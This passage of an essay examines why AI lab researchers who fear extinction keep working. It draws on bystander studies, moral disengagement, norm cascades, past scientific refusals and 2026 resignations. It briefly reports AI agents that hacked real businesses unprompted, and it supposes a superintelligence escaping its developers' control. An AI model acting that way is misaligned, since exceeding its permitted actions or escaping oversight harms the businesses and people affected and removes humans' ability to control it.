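Many of the students who didn't help had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help. Some worried lab staff may be similarly undecided, and could stay that way for years because there is no obvious point at which it becomes too late to act.

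In Darley and Latané's experiment, students who thought four others were listening helped much less often than those who thought they were the only listener. When asked, the students said they had known about the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did. People can be honest and still be wrong about what influenced them, so Palisade's interviews with lab staff can show which reasons people believe they are acting on, but not whether those reasons explain what they do.

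Thirteen students is a very small group, and people often behave better outside the laboratory. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of real conflicts in public places. Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes* reports that they examined 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, and that victims were more likely to get help when more people were around. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. But PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the researchers counted even a calming touch as stepping in, and that the footage came from areas full of bars, where alcohol may have affected people's judgement of the risk.

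The two findings are compatible because a victim can be about as likely to get help in a crowd even though each person is less likely to act. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting a seizure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, compared with 85% for a single listener.

This is little comfort when the danger is AI, because one researcher who objects can't stop the development of superintelligence the way one listener can fetch help for someone having a seizure. If all five listeners had to act for the victim to get help, the chance of that happening would be 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%. Lab staff also aren't bystanders in the usual sense, because they help to create the danger.

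### Keeping quiet at work

Colleagues in an office can see one another, unlike the students on the intercom. In another experiment in 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People apparently took the actors' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

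Employees can create the same false calm by keeping their worries to themselves. In a 2003 study, the management researcher Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common fear was that others would see them as troublemakers. If half a team is alarmed and nobody mentions it, each alarmed person may conclude that they are the only one.

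Silence of this kind is a poor explanation for Anthropic, where, by Coxon's account, people discuss catastrophe openly and politely and then get back to work. It also explains less elsewhere now that more than a thousand lab employees have signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, because worried researchers can see that others share their concern. It may better explain why staff say more about AI in general than about their own employer's decisions, especially at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers.

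### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought people usually avoid harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, but have ways of switching off this self-condemnation. He called this moral disengagement. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, students believed they were punishing other people's mistakes with electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others, and even stronger ones after overhearing someone describe the recipients as little better than animals.

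Bandura eventually listed eight devices. People in and around AI have said things that resemble most of them:

| Device | How it works | Something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harmful act serves a worthy cause | Chhabra of Anthropic, on AI companies' "responsibility to put America's national security first" |
| Euphemism | A mild name makes the harm sound smaller | Amodei, on AI going "really, really badly" |
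| Flattering comparison | Someone else is worse | Coxon, who called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" |
| Displaced responsibility | Other people leave no choice | An Anthropic executive, on why it makes no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" |
| Diffused responsibility | Many people each do a small part | Coxon, who thought he could leave philosophy and strategy to others |
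| Playing down consequences | The harm recedes into the background | Altman, who expected AI to end the world but said "in the meantime, there will be great companies" |
| Dehumanisation | The victims matter less than people do | A man Jasmine Sun met, who called humans "the monkeys" |
| Blaming the victim | The victims have it coming | People Eliezer Yudkowsky has heard say that humanity may not "deserve to survive" |

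Altman's and Yudkowsky's remarks come from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky was writing in 2006 about people in general, so the last row isn't evidence about lab staff.

The list proves very little, even though it looks damning. Coxon praised Anthropic after he had resigned from it, so he can't have been comforting himself about working there. Most of the list would also fit a surgeon. She cuts people open for their own good, calls it a procedure, says that leaving the tumour would be worse, follows the hospital's protocol and works as part of a team. Most of what she says is true, and we don't accuse her of suppressing her conscience.

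In Bandura's account, people morally disengage only when they do something their own standards would otherwise condemn. Suppose a researcher thinks it is right to build dangerous AI if a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. When she gives that as her reason, she is applying her standards, though perhaps to false beliefs about the rival. A critic therefore has to show that her argument is bad before calling it moral disengagement, and even a bad argument doesn't prove that she is evading her standards.

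In a 2005 study of three prisons in the American South, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that members of execution teams justified executions more, and disclaimed personal responsibility more, than guards who took no part. Someone could survey an AI lab in the same way, comparing people who train models with safety staff and payroll staff. But like the prison study, a one-time survey couldn't show whether the work had changed what people believed or whether people who already held those beliefs were more willing to do it.

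### What weapons scientists learned to feel

The closest comparison to AI researchers may be nuclear weapons designers. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, studied them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from the late 1980s and published his findings in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

He found thoughtful people with varied politics, many of them churchgoers. They generally believed that their weapons deterred war and so would never have to be used. Many of them got a good deal of this conviction from working at Livermore, where newcomers learned from colleagues how to think about the weapons. Nuclear tests also strengthened it, because designers who watched a bomb behave as they had predicted came away feeling that people understood and controlled it.

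Gusterson resisted the obvious reading that the designers were in denial, because it assumes that fear is the natural response to nuclear weapons and that only calm needs explaining. He thought the protesters outside the gates had learned to be afraid from the people around them, much as the scientists had learned to feel safe. On this view, neither group's feelings show which was right about deterrence.

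Something similar may happen at AI labs. If Anyone Builds It describes researchers swapping their p(doom) figures at the water cooler, and says they have got used to odds that would horrify a bridge engineer, who aims for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. A new recruit who hears a colleague say "20%" over coffee, then sees him go back to his desk, learns that one can hold that estimate and keep working.

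But the comparison with Livermore fails in an important way, because Gusterson's scientists had learned to believe that the weapons were under control. Hubinger says publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so lab culture has not reassured him in the same way. He and his colleagues may instead have learned to live with alarming beliefs without acting alarmed.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests another possibility, that some executives never really believed what they said. In its account, they understood the arguments and repeating them made them sound visionary, but they didn't picture their own friends dying. It points to what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", arguing that someone who truly expected the end of the world would not follow the thought with a quip about great companies. That is a fair criticism of the quip, but a missing mood is weaker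 evidence of disbelief in general, since plenty of smokers believe the warning on the packet and show no sign of terror.

### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A reason can be both self-serving and true. If a researcher has an interest in believing her work does good, we should give her word less weight but not assume she is wrong.

How much to discount researchers' claims that their work reduces the risk depends on how often they would say so if they were wrong. Suppose that 200 safety researchers work at labs, and that half of them reduce the risk. If 95 of the 100 who help say that their work helps, and so do 80 of the 100 who don't, then a researcher who makes this claim has a 54% chance of being right (95 out of 175), barely better than the 50% we started with. If only ten of those who don't help made the claim, the chance would be 90%. So if rationalisation were widespread, such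 claims would barely change our estimate of whether the work helps, in either direction.

To find out whether a reason really explains someone's choice, we can ask what should happen if it does and what should happen if it doesn't:

| What to look at | If the reason explains the choice | If it is a rationalisation | What we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear after joining | Changes about as much as it does among similar people outside | Falls compared with theirs | Marks says concern rises with seniority |
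| Fear around leaving | Grows before the person leaves | Grows mainly afterwards | Coxon says he was frightened before he left |
| What happens when a reason fails | The person leaves or changes jobs | The person finds a new reason and stays | Coxon left after he stopped trusting governments to act in time |
| When the argument appeared | Before the person took the job | After it | Carlsmith published his views first; Coxon seems to have thought little about strategy at first |

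The evidence is thin, but more of it counts against simple rationalisation than for it. Amodei's public estimates, for example, haven't fallen as his company has grown. If Anyone Builds It quotes a 2023 interview in which he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 he gave 25% for things going really badly. Marks's remark about seniority also counts against the idea that years at a lab dull people's fear, though hiring could explain the pattern too.

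Altman and some of the former employees New York Magazine interviewed were also worried before they worked at a lab, so their jobs can't have caused the fear. But having a job there, or wanting one, could have led them to the argument that made joining acceptable. Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He may have changed his mind because the facts had changed, or because he was tired of only watching.

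Researchers now say that China will build superintelligence if they don't. OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the start, so *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that many people probably found it after they had begun the work. In 2015 the rival Altman worried about was Google. Anthropic's staff have worried about OpenAI, and both companies now worry about China as well. Keeping the same conclusion each time the reason for it changes does look like rationalisation. But Chinese labs were not close behind in 2015, and a sensible person would worry about whichever rivals exist.

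Even a survey that followed recruits from before they joined could leave it unclear whether they were rationalising. Suppose that recruits and people who turned down an offer both start by putting the risk at 20%, and a year later the recruits say 15% while the others still say 20%. The recruits may have talked themselves into feeling better, or they may have seen safety work that outsiders can't see. Psychologists who study dissonance have a similar problem, because people usually choose what they do. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws partly on studies of military conscription, where the state chooses who serves, but AI researchers choose their own jobs.

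One way to test for rationalisation is to ask the companies' staff a question on which they can't all be right. If most people at OpenAI, most at Anthropic and most at Google DeepMind said that their own employer was the most careful of the three, at least two of these groups would be wrong in a way that suits them. We have only part of the answer. Anthropic's staff seem to think that their rivals are less responsible, but Coxon still agreed with them about OpenAI after he had left, so the belief may be correct even though it is convenient.

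People who stay have a motive to believe that the project is necessary, but people who leave can rationalise too. Someone who has given up shares, colleagues and a part in what they thought was the most important project in the world has a strong motive to believe that it is monstrous, and their new friends are likely to encourage that belief. It is therefore reassuring that Coxon still had doubts about leaving two months later, even though a huge audience had praised his decision to go.

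## What makes a kind of research shameful to a profession?

A reason for staying at a lab is easier to believe when colleagues accept it. If they came to see the work as disgraceful, a researcher might find it much harder to continue, even if her own estimate of the danger hadn't changed. Political scientists have studied how such standards arise, mostly among governments, and scientists have sometimes tried to create them for their own work.

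### How a norm spreads

A norm is a standard of proper behaviour for a certain kind of person or organisation, such as a doctor or a state. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide a norm's development into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade everyone else that something widely accepted is wrong. If they win over enough of the group, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm because they want to belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

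Votes for women went through all three stages. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but only twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, some without any domestic campaign. Adoption sped up once roughly a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink found that cascades rarely start earlier. They admit that nobody has a good theory of why a norm reaches this tipping point, or a way to predict when it will. Which states join also matters. Support from Britain and France, which made land mines, helped the campaign to ban them more than support from a country that had none.

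A norm is more likely to take hold if it is clear and specific, and if breaking it causes bodily harm to innocent people through a short chain of events. Smoking became much less respectable once people knew that it harmed bystanders. Campaigners against alcohol never reached a tipping point, though many of them also campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage.

These findings are about states, which, unlike researchers, can't resign or change careers. But professions also teach norms. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that medical training teaches doctors to value life above all else, while military training teaches soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals.

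### How gas and atomic bombs became taboo

The political scientist Richard Price argues that horror alone does not explain the taboo on poison gas, which he considers no more terrible than other weapons that armies still use. An article on the history website Bunk credits the taboo to moral argument, repeated agreements, lucky timing and, perhaps most of all, a habit of not using gas. That habit had not formed by the First World War, when armies used gas on a huge scale even though an international declaration had banned gas shells in 1899.

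Nuclear weapons began with no stigma. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) reports that about 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1957 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought small nuclear weapons would inevitably come to count as conventional.

People came to see the atomic bomb as separate from ordinary weapons, which Tannenwald considers an early step in stigmatising anything. President Truman gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction", grouping atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons. After Hiroshima, American officials had played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because they feared that people would liken the bomb to poison gas.

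Much of the pressure for a taboo against using nuclear weapons came from outside the American government, which resisted the taboo because it wanted to be free to use them. Half a billion people signed a 1950 petition to ban the bomb. The Soviet Union backed the petition partly to discredit American weapons, so a norm can benefit from supporters with selfish motives.

Fear of retaliation, rather than a taboo, might explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that this fear isn't enough by itself to explain the restraint with either gas or nuclear weapons. But the taboo may be weaker than they suggest. In a survey experiment, *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mostly judged their use by whether it would work militarily. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than voters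 do, or it may be closer to ordinary reluctance than to a taboo.

Even a strong taboo can give way when it conflicts with another duty. In 1945, General George Marshall proposed using gas against Japanese troops, hoping to reduce American casualties. Dolan (2013) argues from this case in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that such conflicts can make people ready to do what they would otherwise refuse to consider. A taboo also weakens if nobody objects when someone breaks it. An American Legion article (2013) contrasts President Obama's response to gas attacks in Syria with the Reagan administration's response to Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, which it had played down.

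The nuclear taboo is against using the weapons first. It never made designing them shameful, and churchgoing scientists at Livermore could work on them with a clear conscience. A taboo on use would be little help against superintelligence, because a system that escapes its developers' control could kill everyone without anyone deciding to use it.

### What stigma does, and how people answer it

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) adopts an existing four-part definition of stigma: people label someone as different, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "them" from "us", and then take away status or opportunities. Stigma is therefore more than criticism. A country can score terribly in a published corruption ranking without being stereotyped, set apart, or denied status or opportunities.

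He Jiankui, the scientist behind the gene-edited twins, bore most of the condemnation. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement that called his experiment crazy, and his university dismissed him before he went to prison. Research on embryos continued, but a biologist could now lose a career for implanting an edited one.

Those who face stigma don't always accept it. Adler-Nissen illustrates three responses with the behaviour of states:

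- **Recognition.** West Germany eventually accepted the world's judgement of Nazism and made facing up to the past part of its identity.
- **Rejection.** Austria accepted Europe's standards but denied that it had failed to meet them.
- **Counter-stigmatisation.** Cuba's government rejected the standards and wore its exclusion as a badge of honour.

Which response they choose depends largely on whether they share their critics' values and whether they can ignore them without much harm to themselves. The critics also need to stay united for the stigma to work. The sanctions and diplomatic isolation that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 didn't prevent the full invasion of Ukraine eight years later. *When Stigmatization Fails* attributes this failure mainly to a lack of committed critics and to penalties that were too light.

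A profession has trouble shaming members who don't depend on it. A physicist who depends on other physicists for grants and invitations has to care what they think, but one with a generous employer and friends who admire the work can do without their approval.

### When one refusal brings others

Before a norm exists, somebody has to refuse without knowing whether anyone will follow. How many people follow can depend on small differences between those watching, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must do something before she will do it too. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model would also fit strikes, where teachers without tenure would probably wait for more colleagues to commit than teachers with tenure would.

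Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to refuse a kind of work, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses alone, which brings in the one with a threshold of 1. Those two refusals bring in the researcher with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have refused.

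If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the researcher with a threshold of 0 still refuses, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to refuse. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would describe the first group as a profession in revolt and dismiss the one person refusing in the second as a crank.

The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have refused by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Refusals stop spreading when *F*(*r*(*t*)) = *r*(*t*), meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already refused.

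A perfectly even spread of thresholds is unlikely, but Granovetter found a similar jump with a bell curve. If 100 people have an average threshold of 25 and their thresholds vary moderately, about six end up refusing. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, rises just past 12.2, nearly all of them refuse.

Chance can also give two labs that recruit from the same profession very different histories of refusal. Suppose that 1% of a large profession would refuse even if nobody else had, another 1% would refuse once 1% of their colleagues had, and so on up to 99%. If labs each hired 100 members of this profession at random, about half of the labs would have no refusals or only one, because they happened to hire nobody willing to refuse first or nobody willing to refuse second.

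Friends who refuse can lead a researcher to refuse even when too few of her colleagues have done so. Suppose she would refuse if half her colleagues did, and 48 out of 100 have. If she counts each friend twice, and 15 of her 20 friends among those colleagues have refused, it will feel to her as though 63 out of 120 have, or 52.5%, which is enough for her to refuse too.

A lack of refusals doesn't show that researchers approve of their work. A mass refusal would be just as hard to interpret, because some people may join only because many others have, without thinking the work is wrong. In the model, a small change for one person can also make a great difference. Savings, a job offer or legal protection might lead someone to refuse after one colleague has, rather than two, and this could set off a chain of refusals. If the lab had hired a slightly more cautious person in her place, the chain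 might never start.

Nobody has measured these thresholds in a real profession. The model also assumes that people can see who has refused, and in the first case below they couldn't.

### Five times scientists refused

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for moral reasons. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including many who had joined out of the same fear.

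Rotblat wrote in 1985 that curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave him for staying on the bomb project, which fits Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed to tell people that he was leaving for family reasons. A colleague waiting for someone else to refuse first would therefore not have known that Rotblat had.

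After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended the meeting, including Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, advised against it. Six warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build one.

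The government kept their report secret, and Truman ordered the work to continue three months later. Fermi himself soon did calculations for the bomb. Hans Bethe at first refused to work on it but joined after the Korean War began. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952.

In this dispute, physicists shunned Edward Teller for harming a colleague, which they found harder to forgive than his work on a weapon of genocide. Teller testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, Oppenheimer then lost his security clearance, and some of Teller's old friends refused to shake his hand.

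In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules the next year and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Regulators relaxed the rules as the danger came to look smaller.

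This was the most successful of the five refusals, but it also required the least sacrifice. Biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months and could continue all their other work. They never decided that the research was shameful, and many of them built careers or companies on it.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that would be partly based in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

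That is well over the one-third at which norms tend to tip among states, but the research went on. Other academics applied for the money, and weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work anyway. The pledge probably made the programme look less credible to Congress. The shield was never built, but mainly because it was difficult and expensive and the Cold War ended.

About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against the company's work on drone footage for the military's Project Maven. They were under 5% of the staff, a far smaller share than the physicists had, yet they won. The contract was worth little to Google, and the company badly wanted to keep its engineers. But the Pentagon didn't need Google. Palantir and others took over the work, and Maven grew into a system the American military uses to find targets.

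The physicists and the Google staff got opposite results because they had different kinds of power. Google's engineers could stop Google from doing the work, but they could not stop the Pentagon from doing it. The physicists made up a majority of their field's most respected members, but they controlled hardly any of the laboratories that wanted the money.

### Five conditions, and what was missing

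The cases suggest that a refusal is more likely to spread and last if the forbidden act is clearly defined, people who refuse can find other work, some of them are widely respected, the wrong is easy to see, and the rule also binds rivals.

| Case | Clear line | Other work | Respected refusers | Visible wrong | Rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No, the work was the same after Germany gave up | Yes | No, one man who kept his reasons quiet | No, the project was secret | Germany had dropped out |
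| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, nobody had tested one | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the danger was hypothetical | Largely |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Yes, the programme's money | Yes | Yes | No, it was meant to be a shield | No |
| Project Maven | Partly, since analysing footage isn't firing a weapon | Yes | Few famous names | Partly, drone strikes had killed civilians | No |

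Five cases can't prove that these are the right conditions, and I chose the conditions after seeing how the cases ended. But the table shows that some of the conditions have little effect on their own. Scientists in every case could have found other work, yet most of those at Los Alamos stayed. The hydrogen bomb's opponents were among the most eminent physicists, yet the government overruled them in three months.

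Holding rivals to the same limits seems to matter most, since only the biologists got nearly everyone to stop. But the bomb project shows that removing a rival isn't enough to make scientists stop. Many had come to Los Alamos because they feared Germany, and when that fear disappeared they found other reasons to finish the work.

A norm can sometimes spread even when rivals reject it. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the treaty banning land mines, but 124 states had joined by December 1997. Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a new norm spread. A norm against mines can do a lot of good without those powers, because every country that gives up its mines makes some fields safer. If a single company or country could build a superintelligence that killed everyone, a norm that most developers followed would do much less good. It would help mainly by slowing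 down the remaining developers or making a binding agreement easier to reach.

None of the five groups could point to a clear, accepted example of the harm they feared from the work. The biologists paused their work anyway, perhaps because people will accept a short pause as a precaution. Making work shameful seems to take more. He Jiankui's critics could point to two children whose genes he had altered, for little medical benefit, in a way they might pass on to their own children. The critics also had a clear line to defend, respected scientists on their side, plenty of other research for embryologists to do, and laws or guidelines against the practice in many countries. All five conditions held, at least roughly, and he is still the only scientist known to have altered children's genes in this way.

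## Do the reasons for staying protect the work from stigma?

Biologists could condemn He Jiankui without first working out whether someone more reckless would have edited the babies anyway. Anyone who wants to shame AI researchers has to deal with that question and several others, because many people in the field accept the reasons for staying at a lab. Each reason weakens stigma in its own way, and most of them would stop doing so if certain facts changed:

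| Reason for staying | Effect on stigma | What would remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful rivals would build it first | Makes staying a duty | A slowdown agreement that rivals, including Chinese ones, can check |
| I can do more good inside | Makes staying a sacrifice | The lab overrules its safety staff when it matters most, or outsiders can do the same work |
| Someone else would take my job | Makes refusing look pointless | Labs can't replace the people who leave |
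| The benefits are worth the risk | Denies that the work is wrong | Evidence that a safer route leads to the same benefits |
| We will stop in time | Moves the wrong into the future | The lab reaches the danger point and carries on |
| The pay is good and the work is fascinating | None | Nothing to remove |

### Duty, sacrifice and pointless refusals

The race argument protects lab staff best. A researcher who believes that a careless company is just behind hers thinks she would do harm by leaving. If her colleagues agree, they look down on researchers who quit rather than those who stay.

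The argument also leads researchers to disapprove of work at rival labs. In an online debate about shaming lab staff, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic said that working there probably reduced the risk of extinction, but allowed a 25% chance that it was a terrible mistake. The same researcher thought that capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. If three labs of equal size were staffed entirely by people who thought this way, two-thirds of all the researchers would disapprove of any given researcher's job, but that researcher's own colleagues would not.

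A slowdown agreement with outside checks would give the three labs one standard instead of three. Staff at a company that kept racing would know they were helping it cheat. The agreement would also weaken two other reasons for staying, because nobody could say someone else would do the forbidden work, or that the time to stop was still years away. But if the agreement covered only American companies, their staff could still say they had to beat China.

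Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) attacks the view that safety researchers who stay to influence a lab are making a sacrifice by putting up with a company they distrust for everyone else's sake. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Turner wanted Google to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. About 250 colleagues also signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but in April Google signed a deal whose ethical terms, by Turner's account, weren't binding. Turner asked when a "seat at the table" would ever achieve anything if it couldn't produce one binding provision then.

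Turner admits that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so insiders had some influence. Safety staff may still be able to affect how a lab trains its models even if employees lose an argument about weapons. But if a lab began a training run that its safety team had called too dangerous, people would find it much harder to admire the team for staying.

The claim that someone else would take the job gives weaker protection against stigma. In September NDTV carried a prediction that labs would replace staff who quit over safety. If so, quitting is pointless, but that doesn't make the work respectable. The claim would fail if labs couldn't replace them. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left, including a co-leader of Gemini. But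 they went to rival labs, so even if their departures caused the delay, the industry kept their skills.

People who think the benefits outweigh the risk see nothing to be ashamed of. Critics could change their minds by showing that a safer route leads to the same benefits. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who campaigns against the labs, thinks the AI industry spends around $200 billion a year on research and that the money would do more against ageing if it went directly to medical research. One response to Miller was that people aren't very good at turning money into medical progress. If narrow AI tools that hardly anyone fears began curing major diseases, it would be harder to argue that the world needs superintelligence.

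The promise to stop in time has become much less convincing, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI released a model that it had rated at its Critical level. Staff can still say that today's models aren't the ones that could kill everyone, but they would lose that defence if their lab let AI systems build their successors largely on their own. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon accuses Anthropic of planning to start allowing this as early as 2027.

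Pay and curiosity do not protect the work from stigma, and an interest in money may even count against a recruit at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money instead of the mission.

Money worked badly as an excuse for Coxon. People ridiculed him online for his remarks at Stanford about keeping his OpenAI shares, and The Standard reports that within days he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. This is a rare case of shame changing what someone from a lab did, and it could cost him a fortune. But Coxon already agreed with his critics that the money was tainted. Someone who thinks she earned her shares by making AI safer has no reason to respond as he did.

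### Signs that stigma is growing

The resignations of 2026 could be the start of a shared judgement that the work is wrong. But the three best-known people to leave gave different grounds:

| Who left | Main ground | What he said about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | His integrity, and a world facing many crises at once | Thanked them and praised their kindness |
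| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, June | Google's contract with the Pentagon | Criticised senior people by name for failing to act |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | The race to superintelligence | Urged them to rethink their work |

Sharma's letter, which he reproduced in *Why I Left Anthropic*, condemned nobody, and a colleague could agree with all of it and keep working there. He wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", that Anthropic's staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most, and that he hoped to explore a poetry degree.

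Turner could shame people more effectively because Dean and other senior staff had signed a specific pledge. He said their honest options were to explain how staying fitted the pledge, say they no longer held it, or quit. Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge, but noted that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. According to Axios, several other employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal.

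Researchers who fear extinction have rarely made promises definite enough for critics to hold them to. More than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to help slow AI development, but they didn't promise to refuse any work themselves, so they wouldn't be breaking their word if they kept training larger models.

Turner's criticism had broadened by October. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he said that both OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, and he cited AI agents that had hacked real businesses without being asked to. He and Coxon had left for different reasons, but by then they were making similar demands.

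Some people want lab staff to be treated much more harshly. Miller predicted in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that if AI researchers became as disreputable as white nationalists, those who cared about their reputation would largely leave the field. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* (2025), he argued that lab staff should be "criticized, stigmatized, ostracized, and punished". He included safety researchers, whose work he called performative. He would let people redeem themselves later by quitting, exposing what they had seen and joining the campaign against superintelligence.

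Most of the people who replied to Miller's plea agreed that lab work deserved some moral criticism, but several disagreed about its target. One thought critics should call the work evil but not every worker, because people find it harder to change course after being condemned personally. Another, who had protested outside AI companies, asked how to keep a firm moral stance without destroying every friendship. An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted the tactic would deter anyone. After other commenters brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, the researcher said such comparisons made him less willing to talk.

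The public condemnation that followed Hubinger's statement in September was less personal. Newport told readers they should be angry and endorsed the AI researcher Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on models that can build their own successors. Zvi listed the protest in *AI #195* among ways for readers to get involved.

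Zvi reported in *AI #196* that many people were also accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan to hand power over to AI systems, and that Amodei had replied at length to the latest accusations. Zvi thinks the label is wrong because he believes Anthropic has no plan at all. Labelling is only the first part of stigma, and there is little sign yet that anyone at Anthropic has lost friends, jobs or invitations because of the label.

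Public anger is also a poor guide to what AI researchers think. Lichtenberg warns that when people copy one another's alarm, they can appear to agree far more than they do. A hundred million views of Coxon's thread could include very few from people whose opinion a lab researcher cares about.

### Signs that the work is still respectable

Famous researchers were still choosing to work at frontier AI labs in the summer of 2026, which would be surprising if their field considered the work disgraceful. Axios reports that John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic and that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, was reportedly returning there to work on recursive self-improvement, which protesters later wanted to ban.

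These three moved before Coxon resigned, so they can't show whether the events of September changed anything. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board afterwards to reduce the risk, but he evidently didn't think that serving on it would disgrace him.

Labs also seem to give the most prestige to people who build things. Turner writes that colleagues considered Dean a saint and joked that it would be easier for his CV to list what he hadn't achieved. Dean also had a reputation for principle, but he earned his standing by developing key algorithms, and people don't seem to tell similar jokes about those who stopped a product launch. Axios reports that labs compete for researchers by offering prestigious titles and huge computing resources as well as pay. Safety staff can win respect too, as Hubinger and Marks have by leading teams at Anthropic. This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a fair test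 would compare promotions and computing budgets for safety and capabilities teams.

There is hardly any data on how the public regards AI researchers. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* reports an informal poll with 731 votes, in which attitudes toward them were mixed but slightly positive overall. Respondents to such polls are self-selected, and the result doesn't show what researchers think of one another. The labs don't appear to publish how many candidates turn them down, or why.

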